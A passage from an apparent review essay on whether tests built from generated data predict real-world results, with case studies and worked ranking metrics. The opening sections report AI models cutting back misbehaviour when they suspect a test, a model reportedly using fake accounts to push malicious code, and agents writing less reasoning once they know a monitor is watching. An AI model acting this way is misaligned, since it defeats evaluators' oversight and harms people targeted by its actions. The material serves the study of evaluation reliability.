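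The result of a small experiment on a newer model seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. But the line also gives a clue about what is being measured, so the drop may be another effect of the model knowing the test's purpose. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

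When a model suspects it is being tested, good results are harder to interpret than bad ones, because the model may behave worse in real use. Bad behaviour in a simulation can't be excused so easily, since the model may be wrong to believe that nobody real is involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. They recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

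In the same investigation, newer models misbehaved far less in replays of the incident that AISI and Anthropic were studying. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized an evaluation. If they were cautious for that reason, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

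### Making scenarios more realistic

Anthropic, following Souly and colleagues, separates signs of a test that come from the simulated environment, such as tools that give inconsistent results, from those that come from the task itself. Signs that come from the task are harder to remove. For example, a scenario about misusing confidential files has to give the model confidential files, even if that makes the scenario look like a test.

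Petri 2.0 tries to make the test scenarios more realistic. A language model checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions, adding specific names and background details and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. For Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of voiced test awareness by a median of 47.3 percent, which would take a rate of 40 percent down to 21. The rewritten instructions alone cut it by 21.7 percent and the checker alone by 37.2 percent.

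In the more realistic version, rates of misbehavior mostly stayed about the same, but several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the subtler opportunities to do so. A lower score on this version can therefore mean that the model wasn't really tested.

These figures also include only awareness that a model states. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too but has no concrete evidence of how much. A model's silence may be poor evidence that it is unaware, because models can write less when they think someone is reading. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, mentions OpenAI tests in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

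With the third version of Petri, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company, and combined Petri with Bloom. The new version also came with an add-on called Dish. In the original Petri, the auditor invents the tested model's instructions and tools. *How Dish Differs from Petri*, by Meridian Labs, explains that Dish instead runs the model inside the software that people use it with, such as a coding assistant, which supplies its own instructions and tools. The auditor still makes up what the tools return, according to the blog Useful Machines, and Dish doesn't make an implausible task plausible.

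None of these changes shows how a model behaves in real use, so developers also need to observe it there. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulations and monitoring of the company's internal use alongside fixed tests.

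## Whether results on generated data hold for real data

OpenAI can compare its tests with production because it has records of both. Other researchers have made similar comparisons by scoring a group of systems on both generated and real data. An evaluator can check whether each system gets the same score, whether the systems rank in the same order, or whether a change in conditions has the same effect. Evidence for one of these is not always evidence for the others. If fog lowers every vision system's score by 5 points on generated images and 20 points on real photographs, the generated images can still rank the systems correctly, but they will make fog look far less harmful than it is.

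### Measuring agreement

Suppose four systems get these scores.

| System | Real data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the differences between the scores, here (0.10 + 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.095.

Rank correlation compares only the order. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, Spearman's version is

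ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

P and Q each move by one place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's version, τ, counts pairs of systems. Five of the six pairs have the same order on both kinds of data and one does not, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Both versions run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

Regret is the performance on real data that an evaluator loses by choosing the system that does best on generated data. Choosing Q gives a real score of 0.79 instead of P's 0.80, a regret of 0.01. If P's real score were 0.99, neither rank correlation would change, but the regret would be 0.20.

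*Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (2024) warns that ordinary rank correlation is most easily disturbed among nearly equal systems, where the order matters least. Some robotics researchers therefore weight each wrongly ordered pair by the difference in the two systems' real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) takes the largest such difference for each system and averages these values over all systems. In the example, this gives (0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.005.

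All these measures also depend on which systems the evaluator includes. *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) scores a generator by the share of pairs of systems it puts in the right order, and points out that including several versions of one method counts the same mistake several times.

### Road debris in drone images

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four vision systems on 76 real drone images of road debris and 200 generated ones. An image model made the generated images by editing frames from real drone videos. Reviewers discarded poor images, and annotators drew a box around each piece of debris. The table gives F1 scores, which are lower when a system makes more false detections or misses more debris.

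| System | Real | Generated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | −0.076 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | −0.099 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | −0.124 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | −0.205 |

The mean absolute error is 0.126, so scores on the generated images are a poor estimate of scores on real images. The four systems rank in the same order on both, but a random order would match one time in 24.

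The team resampled each set 10,000 times to see how much the result depended on the particular images. Gemini came first every time on both sets. Its lead over each of the other systems was statistically clear, but the three differences among those systems were not. The team also drew 76 of the 200 generated images at a time, to match the size of the real set. Gemini again came first in all 10,000 draws, but the full ranking matched the ranking on real images in only 71.44 percent of them. All these draws reuse the same 200 images, so they can't show whether images from a different generator would give the same result.

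The systems also made different mistakes on the two sets. Rex-Omni reported 1.9 false detections per real image and 10.2 per generated image, although it made about the same number of correct detections in both. An estimate of its false detections based on the generated images would have been more than five times the rate on real images.

In the same team's second test, results on generated images matched results on real images less closely. The test compared four object detectors on 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, and 446 generated images of scenes such as illegal parking and water rescue. All four detectors scored higher on the generated images. Faster R-CNN came first on the real images and last on the generated ones, which reversed three of the six pairs (ρ = −0.2, τ = 0). The regret was only 1.3 points out of 100, because all four real scores were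 between 18.3 and 20.5.

Two systems swap places on generated data only if the difference between their score changes is larger than the gap between them on real data. In the debris test, the drops differed by at most 0.129, less than Gemini's lead of 0.200 on real data. In the VisDrone test, the gains differed by up to 14.1 points, while the largest gap on real data was 2.2 points.

Zhi and colleagues also compared the generated scenes from the second test with 194 real images of the same kinds of scene. Pedestrians appeared in 81 percent of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the generated ones. In the water-rescue scenes, only 0.35 percent of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. A shortage of small objects could favor some detectors, but the team did not test whether it caused the reversal. Scoring the detectors separately on small and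 large objects would help show whether it did.

### Face recognition without real faces

Face recognition systems check whether two photographs show the same person. Privacy law restricts collecting photographs of real faces, so Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, asked whether synthetic ones could replace them in testing. They ran 24 models on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 real ones. From each synthetic dataset, they took 3,000 pairs of images in which both images showed the same invented person and 3,000 pairs in which the two images showed different people.

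The table lists six of the synthetic datasets. The rank correlation is Spearman's, averaged over four error measures and the seven real datasets. The distance compares the means and covariances of each synthetic dataset's image features with those of five real datasets. A lower distance means a closer match.

| Synthetic dataset | Average rank correlation | Distance from real datasets |
|---|---|---|
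| MorphFace | 0.87 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 | 52–92 |
| DCFace | 0.77 | 37–68 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 26–58 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 | 230–352 |

MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed with the real datasets about as well as the real datasets agreed with one another. This is a sensible standard because the seven real datasets disagree, so a generated one can't be expected to match them all. The two worst datasets, SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k, are the two that their creators designed for evaluation. Different people look too much alike in ControlFace10k, and strong and weak models separate the pairs in SynMulti-PIE about equally well.

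Synthetic datasets that were more similar to real data did not always rank the models more accurately. The datasets least similar to the real ones ranked the models poorly, but CemiFace ranked them less accurately than Vec2Face despite being closer to the real data.

The choice of correlation also mattered. Pearson's correlation measures how closely paired scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank order. For SynMulti-PIE, Pearson's correlation averaged 0.85 on the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common), but Spearman's was −0.10. This can happen when a few very weak models do much worse than the rest on both datasets, which can make Pearson's correlation high even if the other models rank differently on the two.

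The evidence that scores on generated data match scores on real data is weaker than the evidence that rankings match. Accuracy on MorphFace differed from accuracy on the real datasets by 3.0 percentage points on average, and by 4.5 points on LFW, where most recent systems score close to 100 percent. An error that large exceeds the differences between good systems.

Agreement was worst on the strictest measure, the share of genuine matches that a system rejects when its threshold is high enough to prevent every false match. The average difference was 24 points for both MorphFace and Vec2Face. This threshold depends on the most similar pair of different people, so one odd pair can change the result a lot. The real datasets also agreed less with one another on this measure.

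Seven of the 24 models were trained only on synthetic faces, some of them on faces from generators that also produced test sets. Those models may have had an advantage on test sets from the same generators. Repeating the comparison without them would show how much this affected the rankings.

### Questions about retrieved documents

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tests whether generated questions can rank systems that search a collection of documents for relevant passages and then have a language model write an answer from them. It uses two public collections based on Wikipedia and two collections of business documents. Each had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 questions and answers from sampled documents.

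The first experiment varied the search and kept the same language model. The four versions retrieved one passage, up to five, up to ten, or the top ten regardless of how well they matched the question. The rankings of these versions on human and generated questions were fairly consistent. Averaged over the four collections, τ was 0.84 when the team scored answers with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, and 0.67 with a measure of similarity in meaning. With four versions and no ties, a single swapped pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. Retrieving more passages usually helped, so the correct order was fairly simple.

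The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and varied the language model. The rankings of five models differed substantially between human and generated questions, and some correlations between the two rankings were negative. The generated questions were therefore useful for tuning the search but unreliable for choosing a model.

One reason may be that the systems in the second experiment differed in writing style, unlike those in the first, and GPT-4o was tested on questions and reference answers it had written itself. But rankings also disagreed on measures that use no reference answer, so the questions must have contributed too. The generated questions were easier and more specific. They also differed in format, most of all in SQuAD, where the human answers average four words.

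Even in the first experiment, context precision failed, with an average τ of only 0.08. This measure checks whether relevant passages come near the top of the search results. It was high for every version on generated questions, because the best passage usually contained the whole answer, but on most sets of human questions the version with one passage was clearly worse. A company that relied on the generated questions could conclude that one passage was enough.

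### Physics-like tables

Vepsäläinen (2026) measured regret directly in *SYNTHICS*. The Synthics program learns how often operations such as multiplication and sine occur together in 80 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It then generates new equations with similar structure and computes a table of data from each.

Vepsäläinen used 80 tables generated by Synthics to choose among 20 settings of gradient boosting, a method that predicts numbers by adding up many small decision trees. He ranked the settings on these tables, then checked the choice on 20 physics equations that the program had not seen. For comparison, he also ranked them on tables from randomly built equations ("random trees"), on tables whose answers were pure noise, and on data from the 20 test equations themselves. The ranking on the test equations correlated strongly with the ranking from Synthics, somewhat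 with the one from random trees and hardly at all with the one from noise.

| Source of tuning data | Regret (loss in R²) | Average rank of chosen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Test equations | 0.008 | 6.4 of 20 |
| Synthics | 0.007 | 6.0 of 20 |
| Random trees | 0.009 | 9.9 of 20 |
| Noise | 0.160 | 19.2 of 20 |

Settings chosen with Synthics ranked better than those chosen with random trees, but the difference in regret was only 0.002. Many settings performed almost equally well, so the extra realism had little practical value here. A setting picked blindly would rank 10.5 on average, about the same as the one chosen with random trees, but it would sometimes be one of the bad settings, which random trees were realistic enough to rule out.

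Vepsäläinen also generated the "real" data in this study, computing them from known equations and using the same program to choose inputs, so they lacked the measurement errors and missing variables of a laboratory experiment. The results show that Synthics transfers to unseen equations, which is easier than transferring to measurements.

### Responses to changed conditions

The four studies mostly compared scores and rankings, but *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested responses to change. It used a video model to predict how often several robot control programs would succeed with a new background, distracting objects or an unfamiliar object to handle, then ran the same programs on real robots. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for backgrounds and distractors. With unfamiliar objects, all the programs did badly, which made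 them hard to tell apart. The evidence that a simulator predicts real results can therefore be stronger for one kind of change than for another.

Tests with simulated customers seem to exaggerate how quickly an assistant's performance falls as tasks get harder. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from four countries on tasks for an online shopping assistant. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the assistant's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were also worse substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English than for other people.

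### What the successes share

Rankings from generated data were most reliable when the systems were far apart in performance. Tests on generated debris images could show that Gemini was the best system because its lead on real images was large, but they were much less reliable for ordering the other three. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) gives a theoretical version of this point, with conditions under which two kinds of model keep their order even though the synthetic and real distributions differ.

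Including weak systems can make a generator look better than it is. Van Langendonck and colleagues left two baselines out of their main comparison of graph datasets because they nearly always came last and inflated the correlations. If the other seven networks ranked at random on generated data and the two baselines correctly took the last two places, the average rank correlation for all nine would still be 0.53.

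Systems tend to get similar scores on a test that is too easy or too hard, which makes them difficult to compare. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), an overly easy set of questions written by GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly equal scores and an odd ranking, with a correlation of 0.753 with the human benchmark. The generated debris images were harder than the real ones, but the same system still came first on both. A change in difficulty distorts the comparison less when it affects all systems equally.

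The format of the task and the model that writes it can cause such uneven changes. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied search engines on 51 human queries and 31 generated ones. In their statistical model, having GPT-4 judge the results instead of people raised one score by 0.069, and GPT-based systems gained a further 0.032. A second score rose by 0.207, with no significant extra gain for GPT-based systems. Most of the increase was common to all systems, which is why rankings changed less than scores, but a difference of 0.032 could still reverse the order of two closely matched systems.

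Fitting the generator to real data does not guarantee that its results will carry over either. Zhi's team edited real frames to make the debris images, and Van Langendonck and colleagues matched their graphs to the properties of real collections, both with good results. But SynMulti-PIE's generator also learned from real faces. In Vepsäläinen's test, random equations not fitted to physics had almost the same regret as fitted ones.

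### Realism and reach

Fitting also narrows what a generator produces. To imitate a real collection of graphs, Van Langendonck and colleagues set each parameter's range to cover the middle 90 percent of real values. For one collection of molecules, this meant an average degree of 2.0 to 2.5, with 32 to 84 percent of edges linking nodes in the same community. Graphs with an average degree of 10 would never appear, even though a researcher may want a generator to test such graphs. Ranges like these also leave out some real graphs, as many as 27 percent if three properties vary independently.

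*Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes the same trade-off. A generator that closely copies past extremes may miss new but plausible ones, and one built for variety may produce physically impossible events.

Synthics has a setting that controls this trade-off. Its probability of using a particular rule to expand an operation is

(c + α) / (C + αK),

where c is how often that rule occurs in the real equations, C is the total count for the operation, K is the number of possible rules and α is the amount of smoothing. Suppose C is 100, K is 10 and one rule never occurs. With α = 0, the program can never use that rule. With α = 1, it uses the rule 0.9 percent of the time, and with α = 44, 8.1 percent, close to the 10 percent it would have if all rules were equally likely.

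A generator can cover more of the parameter space without producing less realistic data. Vepsäläinen selected α = 44 because the resulting equations resembled the real ones most closely. These equations passed statistical tests of similarity on all eight structural features, while those from a version without smoothing passed on only two because too many were short and simple. Passing the tests did not ensure full coverage, however, as neither version produced an arcsine or a hyperbolic tangent in 1,000 equations, although both functions occur in the real ones.

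### Where there are no real data

Evaluators often check a generator where real data exist and then use it where they don't. In the earlier two-method example, the three low-noise datasets fit both a generator in which method A's score keeps falling and one in which it levels off at 0.75. Both generators would have a mean absolute error of 0, a rank correlation of 1 and no regret on those datasets, but the method that wins at high noise differs between them.

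*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) proves that if the range of possible classifiers is flexible enough, one of them can be almost optimal on synthetic data but almost as wrong as possible on real cases outside the region those data cover. This holds even when the Wasserstein distance between the synthetic and real distributions is tiny. If the classifiers and the true probabilities change smoothly, there is a weaker guarantee that good results on synthetic data carry over to real data.

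Smoothness also helps in the two-method example, but only over a limited range of noise levels. A leads by 0.08 at a noise level of 0.3. If the lead can change by at most 0.4 per unit of noise, A must stay ahead until the noise level reaches 0.5. At a noise level of 1, under the same assumption, A could be anywhere from 0.36 ahead to 0.20 behind. The assumption also has to be justified independently of the generator, or the argument is circular.

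Good results on several generators are a poor substitute for results on real data. FoundCause, for example, led on three kinds of generated causal data but not on real data. The problem is worse for language models that recognize tests, because they may behave differently in real use. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds a similar gap for simulated customers after comparing 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative and volunteered more information than the people did, so an agent's success with them shows only that it can handle those simulators.

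A generator can still help evaluators decide which real data to collect. In the robot study, researchers searched the simulator for potentially unsafe behavior and then reproduced examples on real robots. The evidence for those examples no longer depends on the simulator being accurate.
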